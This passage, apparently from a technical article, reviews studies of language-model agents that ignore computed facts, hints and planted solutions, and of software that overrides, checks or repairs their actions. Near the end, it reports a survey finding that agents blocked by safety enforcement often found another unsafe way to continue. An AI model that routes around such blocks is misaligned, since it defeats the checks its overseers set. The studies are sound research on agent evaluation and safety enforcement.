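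Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *c* be the action the agent chose. E is the average over all states, weighted by how likely the agent considers each one.

- Total regret = E[max<sub>a</sub> *V*(*s*, *a*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *c*)] = 8 − 3 = 5
- Belief-action gap = max<sub>a</sub> E[*V*(*s*, *a*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *c*)] = 5 − 3 = 2
- Value of perfect state information = E[max<sub>a</sub> *V*(*s*, *a*)] − max<sub>a</sub> E[*V*(*s*, *a*)] = 8 − 5 = 3

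The term E[max *V*] is the average value when the agent takes the best action in each state, which it can do only if it knows the state. The term max E[*V*] is the highest average value it can get from a single action chosen without knowing the state. This second term cancels when we add the last two lines, so the two parts always sum to the total regret.

Now suppose that software works out where the parcel is and writes it into the prompt. This hint reduces the total loss only if the agent acts on it. If the agent believes the hint, the value of perfect information drops to zero, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the state. But if it always goes right anyway, it still gets 3 on average and still loses an average of 5 (10 when the parcel is on the left and 0 when it is on the right). The whole loss is now belief-action gap, which has grown from 2 to 5 although the agent's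 behaviour hasn't changed.

### The two losses before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues estimated both parts for GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 by 9 grid, where the model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Every prompt showed the whole map and whether the agent held the key. They recorded 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. For each decision, they compared the move the model chose after reasoning with the move it gave when made to answer immediately.

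Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs and values, since neither can be observed directly. For beliefs, they used probes, small programs that predict a fact about the world from the numbers inside a model. Their probes predicted the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. For values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns values to states so that the moves the model made look as sensible as possible.

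| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | States new to the probes, before reasoning | States new to the probes, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Across all decisions, reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43% but total regret by only 15%, because the value of perfect information rose. After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with its estimated beliefs, but those beliefs were less precise.

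The loss of precision may come from the probes. The prompt showed the whole map, so the model's position should have been clear. In states not used to train the probes, the position probe's best guess was within one cell of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The later reading came from the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the model named a direction, and the position may have been harder to read there.

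The estimated values are rough too. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the scales may differ. The gap fell in every group of decisions they examined, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### Walking into a wall and reporting it correctly

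Okcu and colleagues also looked at three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. They showed it the same grid again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning, and asked about the cells around the agent. In all three cases, the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

The reports came from separate queries, so the model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked. Three selected cases also can't show how common the problem is. On a larger set of 33 states linked to failures, the model answered 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly, so it can usually read such facts from the map when that is its only task.

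In a further test, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning about a single decision and made it name a move each time. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At some of these points, they also asked six questions about the current state: whether there was a wall on each side, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. Of 682 changes in preferred move, only 14 coincided with any of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct.

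So the model often dropped a good move without making any mistake that these questions could detect. But none of the six questions was about the route. A model can know where every neighbouring wall is and still misjudge which route is shorter, and a computed distance might help with that.

The model's own reasoning also strongly influenced its choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

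The experimenters could often change the model's move by adding one sentence, which said that its second favourite move was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its original choice less than 70% probability, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. These results suggest that everything the model writes after a fact near the top of a prompt can weaken that fact's influence, and that a builder could gain something by repeating the fact close to the point of decision. The added sentence asserted which move was right, though, so the test doesn't show how well a distance or a list of legal moves would work in the same place.

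### Reading the best move from inside the model

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that chooses a bad move has internal information pointing to a better one. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5. Each model had 24 steps to cross a 5 by 5 grid in which it could see only the four neighbouring cells. The prompt listed every cell the model had already found to be free or blocked.

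For each token in a prompt, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Luo and colleagues' probe takes the hidden state *h* at the last token and calculates a weighted sum, *w* · *h* + *b*, for each of the four directions. They chose the weights so that the sums matched the remaining distance to the goal after each move, which software had computed for 1,200 maps. They then tested the probe on maps they hadn't used to choose the weights.

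| Model | Model chose a best move | Probe ranked a best move first | Probe right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |

The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of decisions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe was less accurate, but it still picked the better product in about 40% to 44% of the decisions where the model picked a worse one.

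Some of the "wrong" moves on the grid may have been cautious, because Luo and colleagues treated unseen cells as free when computing the best move but told the model in the prompt that unknown "does not mean free". Caution can't explain most of the failures, though. Qwen 2.5 7B went back and forth between the same moves in 81.2% of its attempts and reached the goal in 12.6%.

### Why readable information may go unused

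Extracting information from a model's hidden state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. The model's later layers may depend on different numbers than the probe does, or combine the same numbers differently.

The probe may also do part of the distance calculation itself. It was trained on thousands of correct answers, so it may combine information that the model holds separately and never combines. Other probes in this experiment could reconstruct the entire known map, with all 25 cells correct, in 72% to 80% of cases, so the information needed to calculate distances was available. On maps where a known wall forces a detour, the distance probe was more accurate than a simple count of rows and columns, so it used more than the positions of the agent and the goal.

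Experimenters can test whether a model uses some information by changing the numbers that carry it and seeing whether the model's choice changes. Luo and colleagues pushed the hidden state in the direction that the probe reads as "this move is better", but the model's preferences changed little. A direction learned from pairs of prompts that differed in whether one cell was free or blocked worked better. When they used this second direction at every step, success on 100 test maps rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Their program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best legal move, which may account for part of the gain.

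Okcu and colleagues had less success with similar edits. Pushing the hidden state towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction. They point out that a failed edit doesn't prove the information is unused, because a different edit might work.

The hidden state matters less to someone building a planner than to researchers, because a route finder can compute the same distances without access to the model's internals. The prompts in Luo and colleagues' experiment listed free and blocked cells but no distances. Their result therefore shows that a model may fail to use information it could infer from a map. It does not show how often a model would fail to use a distance stated in words.

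### A correct calculation and a different choice

Probes leave doubt about whether the model had the information in a usable form. Schmied and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model write out its calculation. Their test is a bandit problem, in which a player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages, so it has to divide its presses between the best button so far and buttons it knows little about.

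A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks with every press, then chooses the button with the highest score. In one simple version, the bonus is √(1/*n*) after *n* presses. A button with an average reward of 0.5 over four presses scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Another with a reward of 0.2 on its only press scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the rule chooses that one. Buttons that haven't been pressed have an infinite score.

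Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By this standard, 87% of the calculations were correct according to the main text and 89% according to an appendix. Yet the model pressed the button with the highest score only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what they call a greedy choice, pressing the button with the best score among those it had already tried. It is unclear whether the 21% and 58% are shares of the correct calculations or of all decisions. If they are shares of all decisions, the model followed about 24% of its correct calculations.

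A greedy choice can differ from the best one only when the highest-scoring button is one the model hasn't tried. So in all of these cases, the model had worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried. It could repeat this mistake on every remaining press, so a failure to try one or two buttons may account for much of the 58%.

Departing from the rule doesn't always hurt performance. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the larger Gemma models lost less than the UCB rule did, because the rule spends its first 20 presses trying every button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short. However, the model mostly didn't follow its scores, even though it had instructions to do so.

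The most effective remedy tested was a program that made the model press every button once before choosing freely. With it, Gemma 2 27B came close to the results of the UCB rule. The program took over the moves that the model tended to avoid, without explaining the rule better or correcting the arithmetic. Pressing every button also gave the model a reward to compare for each one.

### Beliefs written into the prompt

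A probe's estimate can be given to the model as a hint. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tries this in a repeated game where the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer, and a probe estimates that probability from the model's hidden state.

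A player who always chose the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, although the information in its hidden state was enough to achieve nearly all of it.

Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the estimates into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

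One likely reason is that a model that has an estimate of the opponent's behaviour must still calculate the best action. Sometimes the estimate isn't relevant, because one action is better whatever the opponent does. In a sample prompt, the model earns 4.2 or 4.4 points for A, depending on the opponent's move, and 9.6 or 7.9 for B, so B always earns more. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, about half of all games have such an action, and in those games a model that chooses badly has failed to compare the payoffs. The models also favoured particular letters, much as the taxi model favoured high identification numbers.

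Software could also do the missing calculation of expected payoffs. If the opponent chooses A half the time, the expected payoffs in the sample game are 4.3 for A and 8.75 for B, and a prompt could state both. Sobotka and colleagues tested hints about the opponent, so their result is little evidence of how models would respond to hints about the actions themselves.

### Facts that agents find for themselves

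In all these experiments, the researchers decided what text the model would see. Agents that work on a computer also come across information on their own, in files, help pages and the output of commands. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents use such information by leaving a complete solution to the task in the environment, a method they call solution injection.

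The experiments used three benchmarks: AppWorld, which has everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages; Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks; and SWE-Bench Verified, which has faults to fix in real software. In AppWorld, the list of available commands included one that, according to its description, "returns the complete solution to this task". In the other two, the agent's working folder contained a file called "solution.sh". The table shows how often two open-weight models saw the solution or its description, and how often they opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command.

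| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B: saw it | GPT-OSS-120B: used it | GLM-4.7: saw it | GLM-4.7: used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 5.9% |

A third model, a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on command-line tasks, did best on AppWorld. It encountered the description in 90.8% of runs but used the command in only 6.3%. Having the solution available raised the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-OSS-120B completed only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

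Engländer and colleagues had another language model classify the agents' reasoning after each sighting of the solution, in runs where the agent never used it. The classifier found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the solution again in 78.3% of these runs, and GLM-4.7 in 99.6%. The agents may still have considered it cheating to copy an answer without saying so, because written reasoning doesn't record everything that affects a choice. The name of the file made little difference. Agents on SWE-Bench used a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% for "SOLUTION.sh" under the same conditions.

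### Tools and reasoning effort

An extra tool made agents less likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor, testing two models in two agent programs, Terminus and SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, the editor roughly halved the use of the solution, from 16.0% to 8.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 11.1% to 5.4% for a version of Command A Reasoning trained on software repairs. In Terminus, use fell less, from 17.4% to 11.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 21.5% to 19.0% for the Command A model.

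The editor also helped agents complete more tasks in all four comparisons, so removing it would be a poor remedy. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that agents with a dedicated editor start editing out of habit and spend less time examining their surroundings. They ran this comparison only on SWE-Bench, and the results may not apply to a planner with a route finder.

More reasoning helped on two of the three benchmarks. These are the shares of runs in which GPT-OSS-120B used the solution:

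| Reasoning effort | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 27.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| High | 37.1% | 17.4% | 0.5% |

On Terminal-Bench, this was mostly because the model made better use of what it saw. When the solution appeared in a run, the model used it 17.7% of the time at low effort and 45.7% at high effort. On AppWorld, the model saw the command in nearly every run at every effort level but almost never tried it. A builder therefore can't assume that higher reasoning effort will get a model to use a fact that is in the wrong place.

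Telling the agent in the prompt to explore its surroundings and investigate every file it found raised use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 23.1% to 37.1%. The same instructions raised success on the original benchmark, which contains no planted solution, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to react to unexpected information, but none increased use of the solution.

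### A fact found and a fact handed over

The same solution was far more useful when the experimenters gave it to the agent directly. They compared several ways of doing this with GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No solution | 44.5% |
| Solution file in the working folder | 55.9% |
| Solution file, and a message on finding it to consider whether anything seen was relevant | 60.0% |
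| Solution inserted into the agent's first step of reasoning | 61.7% |
| Solution in the task prompt | 76.3% |
| Solution file, and an instruction in the prompt to run it | 81.7% |

The agent could follow the solution, since success was 20 percentage points higher when the text was in the prompt than when it was in a file. A computed fact given to a planner is also in the prompt, so the AppWorld result is a poor guide to how often a planner would ignore a stated route. The result is more relevant to designs that provide a route finder as a command and leave the agent to call it. Similarly, some chess models scored higher when they were given the list of legal moves than when they had to request it.

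The solution also worked less well in the agent's first reasoning step than in the task prompt, perhaps because that step ends up far back in the text during a long task. When a planner acts many times, the program can avoid this by recomputing the fact and including it in every prompt.

The agent failed nearly a quarter of the tasks even with the complete solution in the prompt. When the prompt told it to run the solution file, it used the file in 95.0% of runs but completed only 81.7% of tasks, so some attempts failed even though the agent used the correct solution.

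## Enforcing the facts, and what happens when they are wrong

A planner can ignore a computed fact given as a hint, unless software enforces the fact by replacing the planner's action. But enforcement makes errors in the facts more serious. Kumar and Cohen's model still produced many valid plans from partly corrupted corrections, whereas a program that enforces a wrong direction sends the agent the wrong way every time. *Reliability-Aware Sparse Route Memory for Round-Trip Vision-Language Navigation* (Long, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested hints and enforcement on the same simulated robot, first with exact facts and then with estimates.

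### Walking back along the same route

The robot is a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Its planner is NaVILA, a model that takes a written instruction and camera images and outputs the next movement. The robot follows one instruction through a building to a goal, looks around, and then follows a second instruction back. The return succeeds if the robot decides to stop within 3 metres of where it started.

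Long and colleagues used 50 routes on which the robot had usually completed the outward trip in earlier runs, and they scored the return only when the outward trip had succeeded. Given only the written instruction, the robot returned successfully in 22.0% of cases. It succeeded in 40% when it walked the return routes as separate trips with a fresh start.

On the way out, software stores a laser scan of the surroundings about once every metre. Each stored place is called an anchor. On the way back, the software makes each anchor the robot's target in reverse order. It adds a hint to the instruction that gives the target's direction and distance and the length of the remaining route, for example "route anchor A10 is 0.58 m away, ahead".

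The software can also override a movement. It sorts both the model's choice and the direction of the anchor into forward, left or right, and finds a conflict in any of these cases:

- The model turns one way and the anchor is on the other side.
- The model turns although the anchor is ahead.
- The model goes forward although the anchor is at least 30° to one side.

In a conflict, the software replaces the model's choice with a fixed movement towards the anchor if the laser shows a clear corridor of 1 metre by 0.84 metres in that direction. It doesn't override within 0.35 metres of the anchor, where the measured direction becomes unstable. In every other case, the robot does what the model chose.

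Finally, the software checks the model's decision to stop, using the distance to the start, whether the surroundings match the first anchor, and whether the robot has been getting closer. It can accept, refuse or postpone the stop, and it can force a stop when the evidence consistently places the robot in the starting area.

### Results with exact facts

In the first round of tests, the software took the robot's position from the simulator, so every direction and distance was exact. Researchers call such a source an oracle. Each row of the table adds one form of help to those in the row above.

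| Help on the return trip | Ended within 3 m of the start | Successful return |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| + exact hint | 39.5% | 37.2% |
| + overrides | 81.8% | 70.5% |
| + stop check | 90.7% | 86.0% |

With the exact hint, the robot still failed on nearly two-thirds of its returns. Overrides raised success by another 33 percentage points, although they used the same anchors and directions as the hint.

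Of the 1,604 logged decisions, 32.9% conflicted with the correct direction to the anchor, which the prompt stated each time. The software overrode 17.3% of all decisions. It left the other conflicting decisions (15.6%) alone because the laser did not show a clear path towards the anchor. The model may have been right to go another way in those cases, so it probably chose badly less than 32.9% of the time. Enforcing the direction without checking for obstacles would have been risky in nearly half of all conflicts.

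The stop check helped partly by blocking early stops, after which the robot often reached the goal. It also forced a stop when the robot had arrived but hadn't stopped properly. Long and colleagues point out that the forced stop uses the same 3-metre limit as the definition of success, so part of the gain from forced stops is built into the test.

### Could the differences be luck?

The same robot with the same software doesn't always produce the same result, because tiny differences in computation add up. On 19 of the 50 routes, the outward trip succeeded in some tests and failed in others. A difference between two percentages could therefore be due to chance.

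Long and colleagues judged this with McNemar's exact test, which compares two systems on the same routes and counts only the routes where exactly one succeeds. If the systems were equally good, each of those routes would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability that coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05.

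They matched 24 routes that the robot had walked both as separate trips and as returns. Nine succeeded only as separate trips and one only as a return. If the two were equally hard, each of these ten routes would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible outcomes, and 22 of them are split nine to one or more unevenly, in either direction. So *p* = 22/1,024, or about 0.02, and the return does seem to be harder.

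The next table shows the test results for each form of help. The percentages differ slightly from those above because each comparison uses only routes where both systems completed the outward trip.

| Comparison | Successful returns | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, then with the exact hint | 23.3% → 37.2% | 0.180 |
| Hint, then with overrides | 32.4% → 64.9% | 0.008 |
| Hint, then with overrides and the stop check | 41.7% → 83.3% | 0.0003 |

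The hint's own gain was not statistically significant. The reported figures imply that, of the 43 routes compared, the robot succeeded only with the hint on ten and only without it on four. If the hint made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time. The hint may still help, since the split favours it, and a larger test might confirm the gain. The step from overrides to the stop check was not significant by itself either (*p* = 0.125).

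The hint did change the robot's behaviour. The paths from the runs with and without it were a median of 0.10 metres apart on the way out, when neither run had a hint, and 1.08 metres apart on the way back, when one did. The model may have understood the direction and failed to follow it, or it may only have reacted to an unfamiliar kind of text. Long and colleagues tested only one model and one wording, so another model, or one trained on such hints, might follow them better.

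### Estimates instead of exact facts

Outside a simulator, no program can look up the robot's true position. In the last version of the system, software estimates the position by matching the current laser scan to stored scans. A scan from one corridor can closely match a stored scan from a similar corridor, so the software also estimates how reliable each result is.

It does this with reliability thresholds. The software supplies the hint and considers an override only if its confidence in the fit exceeds 0.90. Before it updates its place on the route or overrides a movement, it also estimates the probabilities that the direction, distance and position are accurate enough, which must reach about 0.68, 0.74 and 0.70 respectively. The probabilities are calibrated, so about 70% of estimates rated 0.7 should be accurate.

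With estimates, 55.1% of returns succeeded, far more than with the instruction alone (*p* = 0.0015) but far fewer than with exact facts. On the 42 routes where estimates and exact facts can be compared, 16 returns succeeded only with exact facts and five only with estimates (*p* = 0.027). The version with estimates was also the only one with a routine for freeing a stuck robot, but that routine was active in just two of the 27 successful returns, so it explains little of the improvement over the instruction alone.

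The shortfall came mainly from missing guidance. The software withheld both the hint and the overrides at 62.0% of decisions, which left the model with only its camera and the original instruction. A slightly lower threshold would have made little difference, because only 30 of the 1,579 decisions had a confidence just below it, between 0.85 and 0.90.

The software overrode the model 130 times, and 124 of those overrides (95%) turned the robot in the correct direction. The probability thresholds prevented another 12 overrides, 10 of which would have been wrong. Without the thresholds, 126 of 142 overrides (89%) would have been correct.

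The stop check had the opposite fault. In 18 of the 22 failed returns, it accepted a stop when the robot was outside the starting area, and the other four ran out of time. Long and colleagues argue that more reliable position estimates would help most, because a robot without guidance seldom gets near the start. But there is reason to require stronger evidence for a stop than for a turn, because the robot can correct a wrong turn at the next step, while a wrongly accepted stop ends the attempt.

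### Abstaining or imposing an error

When a fact is uncertain, the software has to choose between enforcing it, at the risk of imposing a mistake, and leaving the decision to the model. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a rule for such choices that Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. If the probability of being right is *p*, deciding has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, which is less than *c* only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the software should decide only when the probability of being right is above 80%.

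When the software abstains from overriding the model, the model's own action goes ahead, so the expected harm of abstaining depends on how likely that action is to be wrong. Suppose the computed fact and the model disagree at a junction where exactly one of left and right is correct. Let *r* be the probability that the fact is correct, and let a wrong override do *k* times as much harm as a wrong choice by the model. Measured in units of the harm from a wrong choice by the model, the expected harm is *k*(1 − *r*) for overriding and *r* for abstaining, so overriding is better if *r* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If both mistakes are equally harmful, the software should override whenever *r* exceeds 0.5. If a wrong override is three times as harmful, *r* has to exceed 0.75. A wrong override can easily be more harmful, because software that has mistaken one corridor for another may repeat the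 error at every step.

The value of *r* has to come from cases where the fact and the model disagree. Suppose the fact is right 90% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the fact is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the model is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. So when they disagree, the fact is right 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time. With a better model that is right 95% of the time, that figure falls to 32%, and overriding the model would do more harm than good. A builder who upgrades the model should therefore measure the overrides again.

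There are signs of this effect in the robot's logs. Among decisions not close to an anchor, 35.1% conflicted with the direction when it was exact, and 52.0% did when it was an estimate that had passed the confidence threshold. The model was the same in both cases, so wrong estimates may account for some of the extra conflicts.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies a similar threshold to agents that can't be sure where they are. Its software, called a shield, allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief that fits the evidence. Suppose the agent on the twelve-cell grid is in either cell 7 or cell 10. Moving right is legal from cell 10 but hits a wall from cell 7. If the probability of being in cell 10 is between 85% and 95% and the threshold is 90%, the shield blocks the move because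 the probability could be as low as 85%. It allows a move up, which is legal from both cells.

Moving up may lead away from the goal, so caution can make the trip longer. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that an agent can also reach a state where the shield allows no action, even if the agent sees its surroundings perfectly. A builder has to decide in advance what the system should do then, such as wait, ask a person or return control to the model.

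### The route without the model

Long and colleagues tested whether software that can estimate the robot's position and has the recorded route might do better without the model. A simple program that steers back along the recorded path succeeded on 11 of 46 returns (23.9%). On the same routes, the full system with estimates succeeded on 25 (*p* = 0.009) and the model with only its instruction succeeded on eight. The difference between the program and the model alone was well within chance (*p* = 0.648).

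We can't tell from this comparison how much the model contributed. The program was only one simple design, and it lacked the routine for freeing a stuck robot. It also always had to steer by estimated positions, while the full system could fall back on the model's camera when the estimates were poor. Long and colleagues don't report how the program performs with exact positions, where a route follower should do best. The result supports keeping the model when position estimates are often unreliable, but not on a map where the software always knows where the agent is.

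### Code that checks a model's moves

Engineers wrote the robot's override rule. Lou and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the code that checks the model's own moves in 145 text games, including chess and Sudoku. They removed any lists of available moves from the games, so the code had to determine from the board which moves were legal.

The model writes two Python functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. A program plays the game with this code until the code makes an illegal move or crashes, then shows the model up to five failures and prompts it for a better version. If the checking function accepted an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposed it. The program keeps several versions and tends to continue from the more promising ones. On the 32 games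 used for later matches, the process took 14.5 rounds on average.

The finished code reached a legal-action rate of 100% in new test runs of all 145 games. Lou and colleagues then used the code to check the model's moves, with re-prompting as in the taxi experiment. They published legal-action rates for 16 single-player games, seven of which had rates below 100%. The table shows five of those seven, plus Minesweeper. The maximum reward is 1.

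| Game | Legal actions without → with the check | Reward without → with the check | Reward when code alone plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 88.69% → 100% | 0.637 → 0.686 | 0.940 |
| Peg Jump | 67.97% → 98.25% | 0.325 → 0.782 | 1.000 |
| Rush Hour | 82.17% → 97.24% | 0.688 → 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.70% → 96.59% | 0.107 → 0.162 | 0.597 |
| Sokoban | 91.89% → 98.48% | 0.700 → 0.800 | 0.850 |
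| Lights Out | 100% → 99.76% | 0.730 → 0.840 | 1.000 |

Lou and colleagues state that the harness prevents all illegal moves, but these rates contradict that claim. They don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the test games contained only moves proposed by the code, and so missed kinds of illegal move that a language model proposes and the judging function wrongly accepts.

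*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, accuracy has a ceiling, however many attempts the model gets. If a model's moves are legal with probability *q*, and the checker accepts every legal move and a share *f* of illegal ones, the share of accepted moves that are legal is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*). For *q* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, this is 71%. The Peg Jump figures would fit a checker that accepts about 4% of illegal moves, if the model's later attempts are as good as its first.

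Checking that moves were legal helped more in some games than in others. In Peg Jump, the reward more than doubled. In the Fifteen Puzzle, where a player slides tiles into order, most illegal moves disappeared but the reward barely rose, because the model still had no good plan. Across the 16 games, the check raised the average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

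Code that chose every move itself made no illegal moves in these games and scored 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. It cost almost nothing to run. The model had spent up to 256 rounds improving this code for both reward and legality. Lou and colleagues did not try the approach on two-player games, where a program also has to anticipate an opponent.

### Repairing a plan before it starts

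Checking moves one at a time catches an error only when the agent is about to make it. If the model writes a complete plan, software can simulate it to find errors before the agent acts. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the software correct some of the errors it finds.

Their system keeps a graph of rooms, objects and the relations between them, such as a potato being inside a fridge. For each of nine actions, the system stores the conditions the action needs and the changes it causes. It applies the plan to the graph step by step and stops at the first action whose conditions don't hold. At the end, it checks whether the goal has been reached, every container opened during the plan is closed and dangerous appliances are off.

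Suppose a plan for serving a potato begins with "grasp potato", and the potato is in a closed fridge. The missing steps follow from the rules, so the software inserts them without consulting the model:

```
Model's plan:    grasp potato, go to table, put potato on table
Repaired plan:   go to fridge, open fridge, grasp potato,
                 go to table, put potato on table,
                 go to fridge, close fridge
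```

Fixing other errors requires knowledge that the rules don't contain. If the goal is a clean plate and the plan doesn't include washing it, the software reports the problem and prompts the model for a new plan.

Wang and colleagues compared repair with the more common method of reporting errors to the model. They tested two small open-weight models on 100 household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, with plans of about 12 actions.

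| Treatment of the model's plan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Errors reported to the model | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Errors repaired by software only | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Repair, with the remaining errors reported | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Repair alone did at least as well as error reports and needed one request to the model instead of about three. The combination was best because the two methods fix different errors. A program that planned only from the differences between the current graph and the goal succeeded on 60.2% of a second set of 500 instructions. It failed on exactly those that required an appliance, because nothing in the graph indicates that a dirty plate belongs in the dishwasher.

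Stronger models benefited too. On 100 instructions that combined two to five tasks each, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%. An instruction succeeded only if every task in it worked, so an otherwise sensible plan could fail because of one forgotten step, the kind of omission software is good at finding.

These near-perfect scores depend on a test world that follows rules much like those in the graph. Wang and colleagues ran the plans in a simplified simulator where a robot can grasp any suitable object it is close to. The graph doesn't cover geometry, so a plan to pick up a cup that the robot's arm can't reach would pass the check. Errors can also occur before the check begins. Of the 38 failures that remained in the second set with Qwen3-8B, 21 arose when the system extracted the relevant objects from the instruction, and only five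 were plans that were impossible to carry out.

### What enforcement guarantees

Enforcement guarantees that the agent's actions satisfy the rules encoded in the software, as long as the software's model of the world is correct. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow rules nobody encoded or reach its goal.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a program that checks each action before it happens, and can block it, can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at some definite step. The software can enforce "Never move into a wall" by refusing the move that would break the rule. It can't enforce "After every payment, eventually send a confirmation" because the confirmation could always still come later, and the software can't take back a payment that has already been made. The proof also assumes that the software can tell correctly whether a condition holds. If it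 has to rely on a fallible judgement, such as whether an email contains private information, allowing fewer violations generally means blocking more harmless actions.

Checking a whole plan in advance can cover some rules about later steps. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with one before each action, for agents that handle airline bookings, shop orders and files. One rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the software rejects plans that omit this step. Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents broke none of the encoded rules. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52.0% when it had the rules only as text.

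However, the four models completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the file tasks. Without enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 16.3% of these tasks, but only 4.7% without breaking the rules. With enforcement, it finished 9.3%, all without violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports an even wider gap.

This 2026 survey describes enforcement that stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the models often found another unsafe way to continue.

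The count of zero violations also depends on the quality of the rules, because the same rules determine what is enforced and what counts as a violation. He et al. had a language model draft the rules, then checked each clause by hand. They still found rules to correct and add while reviewing their results.

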